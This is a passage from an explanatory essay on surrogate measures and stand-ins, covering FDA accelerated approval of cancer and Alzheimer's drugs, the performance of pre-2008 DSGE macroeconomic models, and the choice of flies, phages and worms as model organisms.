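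Some patients value a delay in progression even if they don't live longer, because it lets them settle into one treatment. In a survey of 95 women with advanced or recurrent ovarian cancer, progression-free survival mattered more to their choice of chemotherapy than nausea, fatigue or the number of clinic visits, though they would give up some of it to avoid severe side effects. For such patients, the delay is part of what treatment should achieve. But Kathy Miller, a breast cancer specialist, told HemOnc Today that it had been "quite hard to document" that patients whose cancer progresses later have a better quality of life. Researchers could settle this by asking patients in trials how they feel, but they often don't.

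### What became of the approved cancer drugs

In 2018 FDA staff reviewed the programme's first 25 years and counted 93 cancer approvals, each for one use of a drug. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* reported that a benefit had since been confirmed for more than half. The FDA had withdrawn only 5% of the approvals.

Bishal Gyawali, an oncologist then at Harvard, and his colleagues examined the confirmatory trials for cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval. The trials had shown longer survival for 20% of the approvals, an improvement in a different surrogate for 21%, and an improvement in the same surrogate for 20% (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Should Reassess Postmarket Trials for Cancer Drugs Approved via Accelerated Pathway*). So about two-thirds of the confirmed approvals had been confirmed with a surrogate. If the same surrogate is enough for confirmation, Gyawali asked, "why mandate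 confirmatory trials at all?"

Three later studies followed other, partly overlapping groups of approvals. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) covered approvals from 2013 to 2017, so that each had at least five years of follow-up, and counted better quality of life as well as longer survival as a benefit. Tibau and colleagues included approvals from as early as 1992. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) followed approvals from 2012 to 2020 until late 2024.

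| Study | Approvals | Converted to regular approval | Withdrawn | Benefit to patients shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gyawali and colleagues | 93 | 55% | 5% | 20% (longer lives) |
| Liu and colleagues | 46 | 63% | 22% | 43% (longer or better lives) |
| Tibau and colleagues | 166 | 61% | 18% | 20% (longer lives) |
| Naci and colleagues | 90 | 57% | 18% | 30% (longer lives) |

The last column doesn't mean that the other drugs were useless. Of the 90 approvals that Naci and colleagues followed, 27 had lengthened life in randomised trials, 30 had failed to, and for 33 the effect was unknown, often because the trials had no comparison group or were too recent. Of the 57 with a known result, 47% had lengthened life.

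Regular approval is also a weak sign of benefit. In all four studies, the FDA converted many more accelerated approvals to regular ones than had evidence that the drug extended life. Liu and colleagues examined 48 conversions and found that 19 followed a gain in survival, 21 a gain in progression-free survival, and seven a tumour response. The FDA granted the remaining one even though the confirmatory trial had failed. In 30 of the 48, the regular approval was for a different use, often earlier in the course of the same cancer. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) quotes Edward Cliff, one of the three researchers, on the risk that if a drug is then tested in different patients, we may never learn whether it helps the original group.

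The FDA left bevacizumab on sale for glioblastoma, a deadly brain cancer, after a follow-up trial in which it improved neither survival nor quality of life. When GBH (2019) asked why, the agency gave no details but said that benefit "can be demonstrated by a number of endpoints, not just overall survival." Richard Schilsky, chief medical officer of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, objected to "sweeping generalizations" about decisions that depend on the particular cancer and the available treatments, but he agreed that the FDA should explain them better.

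### The case for approving early

Someone with advanced cancer may die before a survival trial ends. Tibau and colleagues cite an estimate that accelerated approval brings important drugs to patients about three years sooner. For diseases other than cancer, *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* puts the difference at about four and a half years.

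Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, is the strongest case for approving drugs on biomarkers. It blocks the abnormal protein that drives the disease, and nearly nine in ten newly diagnosed patients in its main trial were alive after five years. The FDA didn't require proof of longer survival, and more patients would have died if it had. Gyawali and his colleagues agreed, but called imatinib atypical because most cancer drugs prolong life only a little. Imatinib's benefit, like that of the drugs that suppress HIV, was too large for side effects to cancel out.

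Naci and colleagues estimated that 178,708 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, got drugs early through the 90 approvals and gained 76,164 years of life, an average of about five months each. Three of the approvals, all for melanoma or lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain. About 21,700 melanoma patients gained an average of 1.6 years each, while about 31,200 breast cancer patients gained an average of less than three weeks each, at an extra cost of $7.4 billion. In the model used, drugs without survival data add no extra life, so the estimated gains may be too low.

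Overall, Medicare paid about $263,000 extra for each year of life gained, compared with a usual American limit of $100,000 to $150,000. If early access had lasted only 17 months, the typical length of a confirmatory trial, the estimated cost would have been about $179,000. Effective drugs tend to pass their trials quickly, while ineffective ones stay on sale during long trials, so delays make early approval less cost-effective.

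It can be hard to finish a trial once the drug is on sale, because patients who can get it from their own doctor have little reason to risk being given a placebo or an older treatment. Schilsky said they are especially reluctant when early results look good. Trials can reduce this problem by letting patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer progresses. Switching tends to hide a gain in survival, but the melanoma drug vemurafenib still showed one.

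### The amyloid hypothesis

Testing whether an Alzheimer's drug slows the loss of memory and independence takes at least 18 months and more than a thousand patients. Measuring amyloid, a protein fragment that collects in plaques between brain cells, is faster, because a scan can show within months whether a drug is clearing it.

In 1992 the geneticists John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out the amyloid hypothesis, which holds that a build-up of amyloid starts Alzheimer's disease and leads to tangles of another protein, tau, inside brain cells, then to the death of the cells and dementia. The best evidence for this is genetic. People who inherit mutations that increase the production of harmful forms of amyloid develop Alzheimer's in middle age, and a rare variant found in Iceland, which reduces production, protects against it. But amyloid is a poor guide to symptoms. Many old people with amyloid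 plaques have no dementia, and tau tangles match the severity of the disease much more closely. Amyloid may also start the disease without keeping it going, in which case removing it from someone already ill would come too late.

Trials of drugs that target amyloid failed for about two decades. In 2002 Elan halted a trial of a vaccine against amyloid after about 6% of the treated patients developed brain inflammation. Researchers later examined the brains of eight vaccinated patients who had died. Seven had been severely demented, including two whose plaques had almost completely gone. Semagacestat, which blocked an enzyme that helps make amyloid, left patients worse off than a placebo did, and Eli Lilly stopped testing it in 2010. Verubecestat, which blocked another such enzyme, and two antibodies, bapineuzumab and solanezumab, also failed in large trials.

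Supporters of the amyloid hypothesis answered that the antibodies had removed too little amyloid, that the patients were already too ill, and that some had no amyloid in their brains. These objections were reasonable, and researchers could test them with stronger antibodies and brain scans. But they also meant that no single failed trial could count against the hypothesis until a trial cleared the plaques early and thoroughly.

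### Aducanumab's two trials

Biogen's antibody aducanumab cleared much more amyloid than earlier antibodies. The company tested it in two identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with more than 1,600 people in the early stages of the disease. In March 2019 it stopped both after an interim analysis predicted they would fail. In October it announced that a fuller dataset showed EMERGE had succeeded.

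EMERGE and ENGAGE both used the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes. A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows them well, then scores six areas, such as memory, hobbies and personal care, from 0 to 3. The total ranges from 0 (healthy) to 18 (severe dementia). In EMERGE, patients on placebo worsened by 1.74 points in 78 weeks, and patients on the high dose worsened by 0.39 points less. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose worsened by 0.03 points more than those on placebo. The drug removed large amounts of amyloid in both trials.

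Biogen argued that ENGAGE failed because fewer of its patients had received the full dose for long enough, since many had enrolled before a change in the rules allowed it. That may be right, but the company came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and only a third trial could have tested it. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes.

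In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, through accelerated approval, because it judged that clearing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. The agency had told its advisers at their meeting that it was not using amyloid as a surrogate. Three advisers resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who worked on several of the cohort studies of cancer drugs. The FDA pointed to a pattern across trials of several antibodies, in which patients declined more slowly on the drugs that removed more amyloid. This was the right kind of argument because it was trial-level, but it depended on a handful of trials, including ENGAGE.

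Biogen had until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial. In 2022 Medicare decided to pay for the drug only for patients in approved trials, and few people took it. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it was discontinuing the drug and ending the confirmatory trial to spend the money elsewhere. This left unresolved which earlier trial, EMERGE or ENGAGE, had the more accurate result.

### Lecanemab, donanemab and what patients notice

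Two later antibodies did slow decline in large trials. Lecanemab, from Eisai and Biogen, received accelerated approval in January 2023 because it cleared amyloid, and regular approval six months later based on the trial in the table below. The FDA denied Eli Lilly's donanemab accelerated approval that same January because too few patients had taken it for a year, but gave it regular approval in July 2024. Roche's gantenerumab failed in two trials and never reached the market.

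| Drug and trial | Length in weeks | Worsening on placebo, in points | Worsening on the drug, compared with placebo | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab, EMERGE (high dose) | 78 | 1.74 | 0.39 less | Yes |
| Aducanumab, ENGAGE (high dose) | 78 | 1.56 | 0.03 more | No |
| Gantenerumab, GRADUATE I | 116 | 3.65 | 0.31 less | No |
| Gantenerumab, GRADUATE II | 116 | 3.01 | 0.19 less | No |
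| Lecanemab, Clarity AD | 78 | 1.66 | 0.45 less | Yes |
| Donanemab, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 | 76 | 2.42 | 0.70 less | Yes |

Five of the six results favour the drug, a much better record than that of the earlier trials. This suggests that removing amyloid helps, but the amount removed is only a rough guide to how much. By the end of its trials, gantenerumab had removed about as much amyloid as lecanemab but had a smaller benefit, perhaps because it worked more slowly.

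Critics of the drugs say that patients can't notice half a point on an 18-point scale. In one widely cited study, doctors began to consider a decline meaningful at about one point in people with mild impairment and about 1.6 points in people with mild dementia, and none of the drugs made a difference that large. Defenders reply that those thresholds describe one person's decline, whereas the trials report an average difference between groups. They prefer to express the benefit as time. If patients on placebo declined steadily by 1.66 points in 18 months, they reached the lecanemab group's 1.21 points after about 13 months, so the drug delayed the decline by about five months.

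Much of the disagreement is over what happens after 18 months. If the drug slows the disease for as long as someone takes it, the gap between treated and untreated patients will keep widening, and after several years it could mean an extra year of living at home. If the drug delays decline only once, the gap will stay at half a point. An 18-month trial can't show which is true, and follow-up studies in which everyone takes the drug have no randomised comparison group.

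The harms are easier to see. Scans showed brain swelling in 13% of patients on lecanemab and 24% on donanemab, compared with about 2% on placebo. Most patients with swelling had no symptoms, but investigators attributed three deaths in the donanemab trial to the drug's effects on the brain. Some patients and doctors may also have inferred from the swelling who was on the drug, which could influence interview-based scores, although the lecanemab results hardly changed when researchers excluded scores from after the swelling appeared. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence concluded in draft guidance in June 2025 that the benefits of both drugs were too small to justify their cost to the health service.

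### The law of 2022 and approvals since

The FDA's threat to withdraw a drug used to be weak. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal and the drug stayed on sale until 2023.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval or within a set time afterward. Companies must now report on the trial's progress every six months. The law also shortened the procedure for withdrawing a drug. An FDA spokesperson said in Medical Xpress (2024) that this lets the agency act "more quickly" when appropriate.

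Past approvals support the requirement to start confirmatory trials early. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs whose confirmatory trials were running at the time of accelerated approval took a median of 2.8 years to reach regular approval, versus 5.6 years for the others. But companies may start trials sooner for their most promising drugs, so the requirement alone may not save that much time. Drugs that lengthened life took 2.2 years to reach regular approval and the others 3.7, and Tibau and colleagues suggest that patients and doctors treat a long delay as a warning. Lecanemab's main trial had already reported its results when the FDA granted accelerated approval, and the drug received regular approval six months later.

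In draft guidance in August 2025, the FDA also recommended that companies running randomised cancer trials collect survival data even when they are testing for another outcome, so that they would notice if a drug was shortening lives.

The use of surrogates has continued to grow. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of 385 approvals of cancer drugs for adults. Overall survival was the main measure in 40% of approvals between 2006 and 2010 but only 18.7% between 2021 and 2025, while the share using tumour response rose from 10% to 42.6%. In recent years, most approvals based on surrogates were regular approvals from the start, and the legal requirement for a confirmatory trial does not apply to those.

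## Macroeconomic models before the 2008 financial crisis

With enough time and money, a drug company that doubts its biomarker can compare deaths among patients on the drug and on a placebo. Macroeconomists can't raise interest rates in half of a country and compare it with the other half, so they experiment on small artificial economies built from equations. These models are a proxy for their target, the real economy, including its rare disasters.

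In September 2008 the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and lending froze in much of the world. *Why Didn't Inflation Collapse in the Great Recession?* (Del Negro, Giannoni and colleagues, 2014) reports that American output fell 4% in the year to mid-2009 and unemployment peaked at 10%. The standard models in universities and central banks did not include banks. Critics said that economists had left finance out because it made the equations too hard to solve, while defenders said the critics hadn't read the literature. If the critics were right, the omission was a streetlight effect across a whole discipline.

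### How a DSGE model works

The argument was mostly about dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. "Dynamic" means that people in the model plan ahead, so their expectations affect what they do now. "Stochastic" means that random shocks, such as a jump in oil prices, disturb the economy. "General equilibrium" means that all the markets have to fit together, so that one household's spending is some firm's income. Economists took up the approach in the 1970s and 1980s because older models relied on past statistical patterns, which could break down when a government changed its policy. They hoped a model built from people's aims and constraints would still hold under a policy nobody had tried.

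Economists usually build and solve one in five steps:

1. They specify what households and firms want and what limits them, and work out the best choices for each.
2. They find the steady state, the path the economy would follow if no shock ever hit it.
3. They replace the equations, which are curved, with straight-line approximations that are accurate near that path.
4. They solve the simplified system, so that today's prices and spending depend only on yesterday's economy and today's shocks.
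5. They choose numbers for things like how often firms change their prices, usually by starting with a plausible range and revising it to fit the data.

The fourth step is the awkward one, because what people do today depends on what they expect tomorrow. Here is a one-equation version with invented numbers. Let π be inflation and c be firms' costs, both measured as the gap from normal. Suppose that

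inflation today = 0.99 × inflation expected next quarter + 0.1 × c

and that half of any rise in costs fades each quarter. Guess that inflation is always some fixed multiple of costs, π = a × c. Since costs will be half as far from normal next quarter, expected inflation is 0.5 × a × c. Putting this into the equation gives a = 0.495a + 0.1, so a is about 0.2, and a 1% rise in costs adds 0.2 points to inflation. Economists do the same for a full model with matrix algebra, and the solution has the form

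sₜ = T sₜ₋₁ + R εₜ

where sₜ lists the state of the economy in quarter t, εₜ lists the new shocks, and T and R are tables of numbers computed from the model's parameters. To forecast, one sets the future shocks to zero and applies T again and again.

Many macroeconomic models represent all households as one, so economists don't have to track who is rich and who is in debt. But with only one household, there is no one on the other side of a loan and no one can default. Many models also assume that each firm gets random chances to reset its price, regardless of when it last did so, which removes the need to track every firm's history. The economist Olivier Blanchard, in a passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*, called this "the most analytically convenient" way to model prices.

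Linearity matters most in a crisis. In a linear model, a shock ten times as large has exactly ten times the effect, but real banks don't behave that way. A bank that funds 100 of loans with 95 of deposits and 5 of its owners' money survives a 3% loss on its loans but fails after a 6% loss, and scaling up the effects of the smaller loss would not predict that failure.

### What the Smets and Wouters model forecast well

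The best-known model of this kind came from Frank Smets of the European Central Bank and Rafael Wouters of the National Bank of Belgium. Their 2007 paper, *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles*, describes the American economy with 14 equations and seven kinds of shock. They estimated the model from seven quarterly series: output, consumption, investment, wages, hours worked, inflation and the interest rate set by the Federal Reserve.

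They compared its forecasts for 1990 to 2004 with those of a simple statistical model, which predicts the seven series from their own recent values without economic theory. The table gives the reduction in the typical forecast error.

| Quarters ahead | Output | Inflation | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% | −8% (worse) |
| 4 | 20% | 46% | 2% |
| 12 | 32% | 74% | 40% |

A more sophisticated statistical model did 16% worse than the simple one at forecasting output three years ahead. These results are impressive for a model that has to be consistent with economic theory as well as fit the data, and central banks had good reason to want models like it.

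But the test covered 15 calm years. Smets and Wouters also estimated their model separately for 1966–79 and 1984–2004, and found that shocks were smaller in the later period. The typical productivity shock fell from 0.58 to 0.35, and the typical shock to firms' price mark-ups halved. In the model, smaller shocks explain the calm, but the shocks come from outside the model, so it can't explain why they would stay small.

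Finance enters the model only through a risk premium, a randomly varying gap between the central bank's interest rate and the slightly higher return that households demand. Smets and Wouters noted that a jump in this premium has much the same effect as a loss of borrowers' wealth in models that include lending. A financial shock could therefore occur in their model, but nothing anyone in it did could make one more likely.

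### Confidence and warnings

In 2003 Robert Lucas, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago who had led the move to such models, told the American Economic Association in *Macroeconomic Priorities* that macroeconomics had succeeded and that the problem of preventing depressions "has been solved, for all practical purposes". When a writer at Time later asked whether he had changed his mind, he suggested waiting "until the recession/depression actually arrives".

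Lucas is often quoted as saying in 2003 that the problem of preventing depressions had been solved. In a paper he presented at Duke University that year, excerpted in Econlib's *Lucas on Keynes* (2016), he also said that the new theories "don’t let us think about" the American experience of the 1930s or financial crises in Asia and Latin America. So he knew the theories had this gap, but if he thought depressions were a solved problem, he had little reason to worry about it.

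In *The State of Macro*, dated 12 August 2008, a month before Lehman failed, Blanchard wrote, "The state of macro is good." Among other reservations, he thought the field suffered from "extremism and herding". In a passage reprinted in Mungowitz End's *Olivier Blanchard on the state of Macro* (2008), he wrote that the typical article follows "strict, haiku-like, rules". It starts from the standard model, adds one twist, simulates the result, shows that the model performs well and ends by assessing people's welfare. Adding one twist at a time is a slow way to model a banking crisis, which requires combining borrowers who differ from lenders, loans that go bad, and depositors who run.

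Some economists did warn about risks in the financial system. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented a paper at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He argued that the way investment managers were paid encouraged them to take tail risks, which pay well in most years but rarely cause enormous losses. Suppose a manager earns an extra 2% a year by insuring other people's bonds, and in the tenth year the bonds fail and the fund loses 40%. The fund has lost far more than it earned from the insurance, but the manager has collected nine bonuses. Rajan thought banks held more of these risks than people realised, and that if they lost confidence in one another, lending between them could freeze and cause a full-blown crisis. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury Secretary, told the conference that the paper's premise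 was largely misguided.

Claudio Borio and William White of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had warned the same conference in 2003 that low inflation didn't guarantee a stable financial system, because dangerous amounts of debt could build up while prices were steady. Borio and his colleague Philip Lowe had studied past banking crises in many countries and found that they were more likely after credit and asset prices had both risen unusually fast.

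Neither warning came from a DSGE model. Rajan reasoned from incentives, and Borio and Lowe used simple statistics on a long list of crises. Chomsky's defence of searching under the light, that science has no other choice, therefore doesn't apply here, because a few people were already using rougher methods to study what those models left out. Most economists didn't treat this as the main work of the field.

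### The charge that convenience chose the subject

Paul Krugman wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* in September 2009 that economists had mistaken beautiful mathematics for truth. In his view, they had fallen for a picture of rational people in perfect markets because it let them show off their skill, and this kept them from seeing that a catastrophe was possible. In 2010, Ricardo Caballero of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that macroeconomists at the core of the field had become so absorbed in its internal logic that they confused precise knowledge of their model world with precise knowledge of the real one.

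Robert Solow, whose theory of economic growth is an ancestor of these models, took the complaint to a House committee. In his *Prepared Statement*, Solow (2010) said that the models failed the "smell test" because they treated a national economy as one person carrying out a rational long-term plan, with "no conflicts of interest, no incompatible expectations, no deceptions". A theory of the 2008 crisis would need to include these, since lenders sold bad mortgages to investors who believed they were safe. Solow also argued that such an economy is always doing the best it can, so the model cannot help a government trying to end a recession.

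Later critics attacked the models' use of shocks. Paul Romer, in *The Trouble with Macroeconomics* (2016), mocked the shocks as imaginary forces that economists invoke to explain whatever happened. He also argued that the models have too many parameters for the data to determine, so the economist's assumptions shape the results in ways that are hard to see. Smets and Wouters openly report some of this in their paper. They fixed five parameters in advance, three of them because the seven series contain no information on them. They assumed a value of about 2.0 for how readily people work more when wages rise, and the data moved it only to 1.8. Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2018 that economists should judge a model by how it handles deep downturns, because those do the most damage. He thought a model in which outside shocks cause downturns can't help, because the economy usually brings them on itself.

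### What the defenders answered

V. V. Chari, an economist at the University of Minnesota, testified at the same hearing as Solow. His *Testimony before the Committee on Science and Technology* (2010) listed seven claims that critics made about the models and called them all false. Central banks' standard model had sticky prices and wages. Many models had unemployment, and many had households that differed from one another. About 50 of the 440 papers at a recent conference of DSGE modellers dealt with policy, and none of them concluded that the government should do nothing. On the criticism that the models had a single household, New Monetarism's *Solow in Grumpy Old Man Mode* (2010) said more bluntly that Solow "hasn't been paying attention".

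Chari's best example was Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis. As an academic, he had spent much of his career putting financial trouble into macroeconomic models. In 1999 Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist published a DSGE model with what they called a financial accelerator. In the model, firms borrow to buy equipment, and lenders can't easily tell which firms will fail, so they charge higher interest to firms with little money of their own at stake. Suppose a firm has equipment worth 100 and debts of 80, so its owners' stake is 20. If the equipment loses 5% of its value, the stake falls by a quarter, to 15. Lenders then charge more, the firm buys less equipment, the price of equipment falls further, and the stake shrinks again.

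Some economists had already modelled financial frictions, the obstacles that make borrowing cost more than it would in a perfect market. But the streetlight criticism is about where most economists looked, and eight years after the 1999 paper, the most celebrated forecasting model still left out the financial accelerator.

Chari conceded that point, saying that the models "failed to emphasize the risks" even though economists "had all the ingredients to see the problem". He explained that modellers of the American economy wanted to match American data since the Second World War, when severe financial crises were rare. Economists who studied other countries had long built models of crises because those countries kept having them. Chari also recalled theoretical work from the late 1970s by John Kareken and Neil Wallace, which implied that banks would gamble if the government was expected to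 rescue them. Many economists had dismissed it because they doubted that investors were so calculating.

His first explanation, though offered as a defense, describes the streetlight effect. Economists tested their models on postwar American data because the data were clean, easy to get and covered a long period, and a model without banks passed. Including finance might not have helped on that test. Marco Del Negro, Raiden Hasegawa and Frank Schorfheide later compared forecasts from 1992 to 2011 and found that a model with financial frictions did better in periods of financial distress and worse in quiet ones. A forecaster who kept the model with the better record in the 1990s would have discarded the one that was more useful in 2008.

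### Forecasting the slump with an older model

Del Negro, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and Schorfheide, of the University of Pennsylvania, also tested what the older tools could have done at the time. In *DSGE Model-Based Forecasting* (2012), they used the Smets and Wouters model, with a small addition for long-run inflation expectations, and a second version with the financial accelerator. They gave each version only the data a forecaster would have had on each of three dates, and compared its forecasts with the average of the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters.

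The second version also used a new data series, the credit spread. This is the gap between the interest rate on bonds of middling-quality companies and the rate on ten-year government bonds, and it widens when investors fear that companies won't repay. In the accelerator model,

spread = ζ × (firms' assets relative to their owners' stake) + outside disturbances

where ζ measures how strongly lenders react to a firm's debts. If ζ and the financial disturbances are zero, the model turns back into the one without lending.

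In October 2007, just after the first trouble in credit markets, the Blue Chip forecasters expected growth of 0.5% a quarter or more. All versions of the model forecast lower growth, barely above zero in early 2008. Del Negro and Schorfheide wrote that the versions with lending put the chance of shrinking output in each quarter at 50% or more, but in a plain-language account with Herbst a month later, they said only that it was above 25%. A recession began that December. By July 2008, the versions with lending forecast no growth at the end of the year and, unlike the professionals, no strong rebound in 2009. No version came close to predicting the collapse that followed.

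On the third date, 10 January 2009, the timing of the data made a great difference. Official output figures ran only to September, and the average spread for July to September had barely moved because Lehman failed in the middle of September. Del Negro and Schorfheide therefore ran the lending model twice, the second time adding the spread and the Federal Reserve's interest rate for October to December, which were already public.

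| Version of the model | Growth in the last quarter of 2008 |
|---|---|
| Without lending | +0.5% |
| With lending, data to September | 0% |
| With lending, plus spreads and interest rate to December | About the same as the Blue Chip forecast |
| What happened | −1.7% |

A fall of 1.7% in a quarter is an annual rate of more than 6%. The forecast from the version of the model without lending was off by 2.2 percentage points, whereas the typical error one quarter ahead in Smets and Wouters's test on the 1990s and early 2000s was less than 0.6 points.

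Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide (2014), in *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models*, estimated the lending model on data up to September 2008, added the spread and interest rate for the last quarter of that year, and forecast the next four years. The model predicted a deep slump and a weak recovery, and its forecast for the level of output in the third quarter of 2012 was very close to the real one. It also got inflation roughly right. Older statistical rules, which predict inflation from unemployment and past inflation, predicted that prices would fall by about 2% a year when given the actual unemployment figures. The lending model did not, because its firms set prices by the costs they expect in later years, as in the one-equation example above, and they expect costs to recover.

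The model did less well on the costs themselves, which fell far more than it forecast. When the three economists put in the true path of costs, the inflation forecast dropped only modestly. The error therefore didn't overturn their result, but the model was right about inflation partly for the wrong reason. They also used revised data that nobody had in 2008, and reported that this made little difference.

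### Failing to predict and failing to represent

Economists shouldn't be faulted for failing to predict the date of the crisis, any more than hydrologists are for failing to predict the year of a flood. Rajan didn't give a date either, and if investors could foresee the day of a crash, they would sell beforehand and bring it forward. But a model in which a crash can't happen is no use for preparing for one, just as a model in which a river can't leave its banks is no use for deciding how high to build a wall.

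A more serious complaint is that the standard models couldn't represent a crisis at all. The collapse of late 2008 lay far in the tails of the October 2007 forecasts from the model without lending, and it fell outside the 90% range even in the versions with lending. A central banker who relied on those ranges would have treated the event as close to impossible. When Del Negro and Schorfheide ran the model without lending on the completed data, it reproduced the slump only by attributing most of it to shocks in how people valued the future and in how efficiently savings turned into equipment. They interpreted these shocks as proxies for trouble in the financial markets. Romer objected to this kind of explanation because a model that can attribute any event to a new shock is hard to prove wrong.

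The January 2009 exercise is good evidence that an existing model could represent what happens after credit dries up. Given the rise in spreads, the model produced a slump of about the right depth and a recovery as slow as the real one, using only parts published before 2008. This would have helped a government decide how large a rescue to mount, and it is more than most critics would have expected. In Angry Bear's *Comment on Del Negro, Giannoni & Schorfheide (2014)*, a writer who describes himself as very hostile to the whole research programme admitted to being "more favorably impressed than I would like to be".

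The forecast is much weaker evidence that the field could have seen the crisis coming. The quarter being forecast had already ended by 10 January 2009. The spreads that made the forecast accurate were a result of the panic, and in the model they rise because of an outside disturbance, described in the equations as a sudden widening in the range of business owners' abilities. Nobody thinks this happened in September 2008. The model's banks pool their loans and never fail, and its borrowers are firms buying equipment, whereas the real crisis began with home loans and the banks that had borrowed to hold them. Del Negro and Schorfheide also chose this version knowing that the disaster had been financial, and a forecaster in 2007 would have had to choose it without that knowledge.

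So the critics were right about the models economists routinely used, but wrong about the tools available to them. Economists already had models of at least the aftermath of a crash, but most of the field didn't use them because other questions were so easy to study.

### What economists changed

The first change was better data. In 2012 Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor found that rapid credit growth was a good predictor of banking crises in 14 countries from 1870 to 2008. Robin Greenwood, Samuel Hanson, Andrei Shleifer and Jakob Sørensen reported in 2022 that after three years in which credit and asset prices had both risen fast, the chance of a crisis in the next three years was about 40%, compared with about 7% in normal times. These findings gave much better evidence for Borio and Lowe's idea. Bank regulators had adopted a version of it in 2010, when they agreed to use the gap between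 credit and its long-run trend as a guide to when banks should build up extra capital.

Modellers also extended the older work on lending to banks. In 2011 Gertler and Peter Karadi published a DSGE model in which banks can borrow only in proportion to their own capital, and used it to study the Federal Reserve's emergency lending. In 2020 Gertler, Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Andrea Prestipino published one in which depositors may panic, but only if the banks are already weak. They solved it without a linear approximation, because a linear model can't represent a threshold such as a bank run. This model comes much closer to meeting Stiglitz's demand, because the economy's vulnerability depends on what the banks did beforehand.

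Other economists dropped the single household from their models. Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Giovanni Violante showed in 2018 that in a model where many families have little cash to spare, a cut in interest rates raises spending mostly by raising wages and employment, and only a little by discouraging saving. Such models used to be very slow to solve. Adrien Auclert and colleagues published a method in 2021 that solves them in seconds, and central banks can now estimate them much as they did the Smets and Wouters model.

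The new method is fast because it makes a familiar simplification: it keeps each family's choices in full detail but usually treats shocks to the whole economy as small and their effects as linear. Convenience still influences what economists study, although they can now study more. In 2023 Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Samuel Hurtado and Galo Nuño used neural networks to solve a model with unequal households and an indebted financial sector, without this restriction. In their model, the economy moves between calm and turbulent periods without a large shock. Models like this are still small and hard to estimate, and central banks mostly forecast with models descended from the linear ones.

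Blanchard has moved part of the way towards the critics. Bruegel's *The state of macro redux* (2016) reports that he still wanted DSGE models to be the framework in which economists combine their various findings, but said that the models weren't doing that job yet.

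## Flies, worms and mice as stand-ins for humans

Biologists who want to understand people also work on convenient substitutes, and unlike macroeconomists they can sometimes test the substitution directly. A model organism is a species that biologists study in the expectation that the findings will hold for other species. (Alignment researchers have borrowed the term for AI models deliberately trained to misbehave.) Biologists chose the most famous model organisms largely for convenience, and studying them led to basic discoveries about human cells. Mice are much more closely related to us than flies or worms are, but in several diseases, results in mice have poorly predicted which drugs will help patients.

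### Why biologists chose such small creatures

Thomas Hunt Morgan began breeding fruit flies at Columbia University around 1908. A female lays hundreds of eggs, which become adults in less than two weeks. His group raised the flies in milk bottles on mashed banana, and anyone with a hand lens could sort them by eye colour or wing shape and count them.

The physicist Max Delbrück later joined Morgan's department in California, found fly genetics too complicated, and turned to bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A single phage enters a bacterium, and about half an hour later the cell bursts and releases a hundred or more new phages. Researchers count phages by spreading a diluted sample over a dish of bacteria and counting the clear spots where each virus has killed the cells around it. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase labelled the protein of some phages with radioactive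 sulphur and the DNA of others with radioactive phosphorus. They let the phages infect bacteria, then shook off the empty viruses in a kitchen blender. Most of the sulphur came off, while most of the phosphorus had entered the cells, which was strong evidence that genes are made of DNA.

Sydney Brenner, a biologist in Cambridge, chose his animal more deliberately. In June 1963 he wrote to Max Perutz, who ran his laboratory, that the classical problems of molecular biology had been solved or soon would be, and that he wanted to study how animals develop and how nervous systems work. He needed an animal he could breed almost as easily as bacteria, and he settled on *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent soil worm about a millimetre long. It eats bacteria and goes from egg to adult in about three and a half days. Most worms fertilise themselves, so a mutant doesn't need a mate to reproduce.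 The adult has only 959 body cells, 302 of them nerve cells, so a small team could hope to follow every one.

Brenner later recalled that James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had said he wouldn't have given him a penny for the project because it was 20 years ahead of its time. Watson was roughly right about the nervous system. Brenner's colleagues published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm's nervous system in 1986, and biologists still can't fully explain the worm's behaviour from the diagram. The greatest successes of worm research came in other areas.

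In 1995 the biologist Jessica Bolker argued more generally that laboratories favour species that develop quickly and in the same way every time, and that such species may be unusual for that reason. In the worm, a cell's ancestry largely determines what it becomes. Mammals are more flexible, and an early mouse embryo can lose a cell and still grow into a normal mouse.

### Morgan's flies and human inheritance

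In 1910 Morgan found a white-eyed male among his red-eyed flies and mated it with red-eyed females. The offspring had red eyes, except for three white-eyed males, which he attributed to new mutations. He then bred the red-eyed offspring with one another and counted 2,459 red-eyed females, 1,011 red-eyed males, 782 white-eyed males and no white-eyed females.

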